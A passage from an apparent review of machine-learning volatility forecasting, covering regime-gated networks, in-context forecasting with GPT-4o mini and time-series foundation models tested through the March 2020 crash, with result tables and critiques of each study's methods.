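The results depended heavily on where the variables entered the model. When Ye and Borde gave them to the ordinary network as extra inputs, all 30 training runs produced very large errors on the test data, compared with three without them. One likely reason is covariate shift. The market's volatility is the same for every share on a given day, so two years of training data contain few distinct values, and a network can extrapolate wildly when a value falls outside the training range. In the gate, the same variable can only move weights between 0 and 1.

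The results support using the method to rank shares more than to measure risk, because its typical error in the level of volatility was only 0.7% lower than the ordinary network's. The sample also leaves out every company delisted before the end of 2025, which probably excludes some of the worst crisis losses.

Ye and Borde found that a gradual mix of experts beat assigning each case to a single one. *RegimeFolio* (Zhang, Goel and colleagues, 2025) assigns each day to a single regime and fits separate models for low, medium and high values of the VIX. The system returned 137% on 34 large US shares from 2020 to 2024, with forecast errors 15–20% lower than those of the models it was compared with. The sample is favourable, since it covers large companies in mostly rising years. The regimes are also relative, because the thresholds divide the past year's VIX values into thirds. A "high" day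 in a quiet year may be unremarkable, so the high-volatility model can enter a crisis after recent training mostly on the higher-VIX days of a calm market.

### Language models forecasting from examples

A language model can forecast from past cases in its prompt, without retraining. Asaad, Hamidi and Bereyhi (2026), in *Regime-Aware Financial Volatility Forecasting via In-Context Learning*, did this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model forecast the next day's squared return from a prompt containing the latest seven days of returns and five solved examples from a pool of 500. If the last three days had been volatile, more of the examples came from volatile periods.

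| S&P 500 forecasts | Average error, all days | Low-volatility days | High-volatility days |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAR (daily, weekly and monthly averages) | 1.17 | 0.25 | 4.85 |
| GARCH with a stronger response to losses | 1.33 | 0.72 | 3.76 |
| Language model, no examples | 1.72 | 0.87 | 5.09 |
| Language model, random examples | 1.22 | 0.65 | 3.12 |
| Language model, examples matched to the regime | 1.14 | 0.65 | 2.73 |

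The errors in the table are in units of 0.0001. Examples helped the language model a lot, and matching them to the regime brought its error on volatile days 27% below that of the best older model. The paper's introduction gives 27% as the reduction in overall error, but the overall reduction in the table is under 3%. On calm days, the language model's error was more than twice HAR's.

Asaad and colleagues sorted the test days into calm and volatile by the squared return that the models were trying to predict, which nobody knows beforehand. This makes models that forecast high look better on volatile days. Doubling a model's forecasts would tend to improve its results on those days and worsen them on calm ones. The S&P 500 figures also imply that volatile days made up 20% of the test for the older models but about 23% for the language model given examples, so the two groups may not have been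 tested on the same days. Asaad and colleagues did not check whether the language model's training data covered the test period, though that data probably included accounts of March 2020.

Artificial data avoid this last problem. *FinStressTS* (2026) tested 15 forecasting models on series generated by known mechanisms. Models that did well when volatility only clustered could do much worse when the series switched regimes or jumped. Neural networks that forecast whole distributions were often badly calibrated under heavy tails and stress.

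### Foundation models through a crisis

Foundation models address the shortage of crises in a single asset's history, which may contain one or none. They are pretrained on thousands of series that include many kinds of sudden change, though mostly outside finance. Brini compared nine of them, without further training, with eight standard statistical models. The table gives the average loss before and after 1 March 2020, on a measure that is zero for a perfect forecast and penalizes forecasts that are too low more than ones that are too high.

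| Model | One day ahead, before | One day ahead, after | 22 days ahead, before | 22 days ahead, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-HAR | 0.205 | 0.192 | 0.353 | 0.548 |
| HAR with an input for price jumps | 0.199 | 0.231 | 0.344 | 0.580 |
| Tiny Time Mixers (foundation model) | 0.203 | 0.188 | 0.360 | 0.535 |
| TimesFM 2.5 (foundation model) | 0.204 | 0.192 | 0.400 | 0.639 |
| Chronos-Bolt, base version (foundation model) | 0.219 | 0.205 | 0.416 | 0.652 |
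| Lag-Llama (foundation model) | 0.267 | 0.301 | 0.349 | 0.556 |

For forecasts a month ahead, the loss of every model in the table, pretrained or not, rose by about half or more. For forecasts a day ahead, most models did slightly better than before. The later period runs to January 2026, so the crash is only a small part of it.

The second row is a small example of a refinement that suited calm markets. HAR versions with extra inputs were among the best models before March 2020 and among the worst afterwards at the shorter horizons. Brini attributes this to those inputs being measured with more noise when volatility is high. The differences are uneven across assets, however. Over the whole sample, the version with jumps was significantly worse than Log-HAR on only 11 of the 50 assets.

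Only Tiny Time Mixers, the smallest foundation model, beat Log-HAR at every horizon. For an investor aiming at constant volatility, its advantage was worth about 0.02% of wealth a year before trading costs, compared with 0.46% for a perfect daily forecast. Tiny Time Mixers did clearly better than neural networks and boosted trees that Brini trained on each asset's own latest 1,000 days, which suggests that pretraining on other series helps. Averaging its forecasts with Log-HAR's gave about the same accuracy as the best single model.

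These models can no longer be tested cleanly on the 2020 crash, because their developers trained them after it and the training data may include it. Brini compared each model's accuracy before and after the date of its weights and found no sign that overlap between the training and test data had helped. But the periods after those dates are short. For Tiny Time Mixers and Chronos-Bolt, they include the tariff panic of April 2025, though Brini doesn't report results for it separately.

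Other tests also show that the models are competitive with older ones but no more immune to shocks. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* reports that three of them matched or beat standard economic models on one series. Their accuracy fell during rapid shocks, then recovered faster than the older models' accuracy did. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) cites a study of 5,000 Chinese shares in which foundation models did not beat simple volatility benchmarks. For stock returns, which are much harder to predict than volatility, *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) found that generic pretraining did not give reliably good results across models and measures.

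Extreme losses are a particular weakness. As Jheng and colleagues used them, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 forecast no quantile below the 10th percentile, so the researchers had to extend the forecasts to 1% with a Student-t curve. A correct forecast scores zero on their test of expected shortfall. Without adjustment, each of the three models scored between −5.9 and −9.4 on at least one series, meaning that losses beyond the VaR totalled about seven to ten times what the forecasts implied. Errors in the exchange-rate data may explain some of these scores, and the 250-day adjustment brought the worst of them to about −2.

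Retraining on financial data has had mixed results so far. Goel et al. (2024) found that it significantly improved TimesFM's VaR forecasts, and the retrained model was among the best at every VaR level they tested. Brini retrained Tiny Time Mixers and another model on US share volatility up to 2021, but this did not consistently improve either model's performance from 2022 to 2026.
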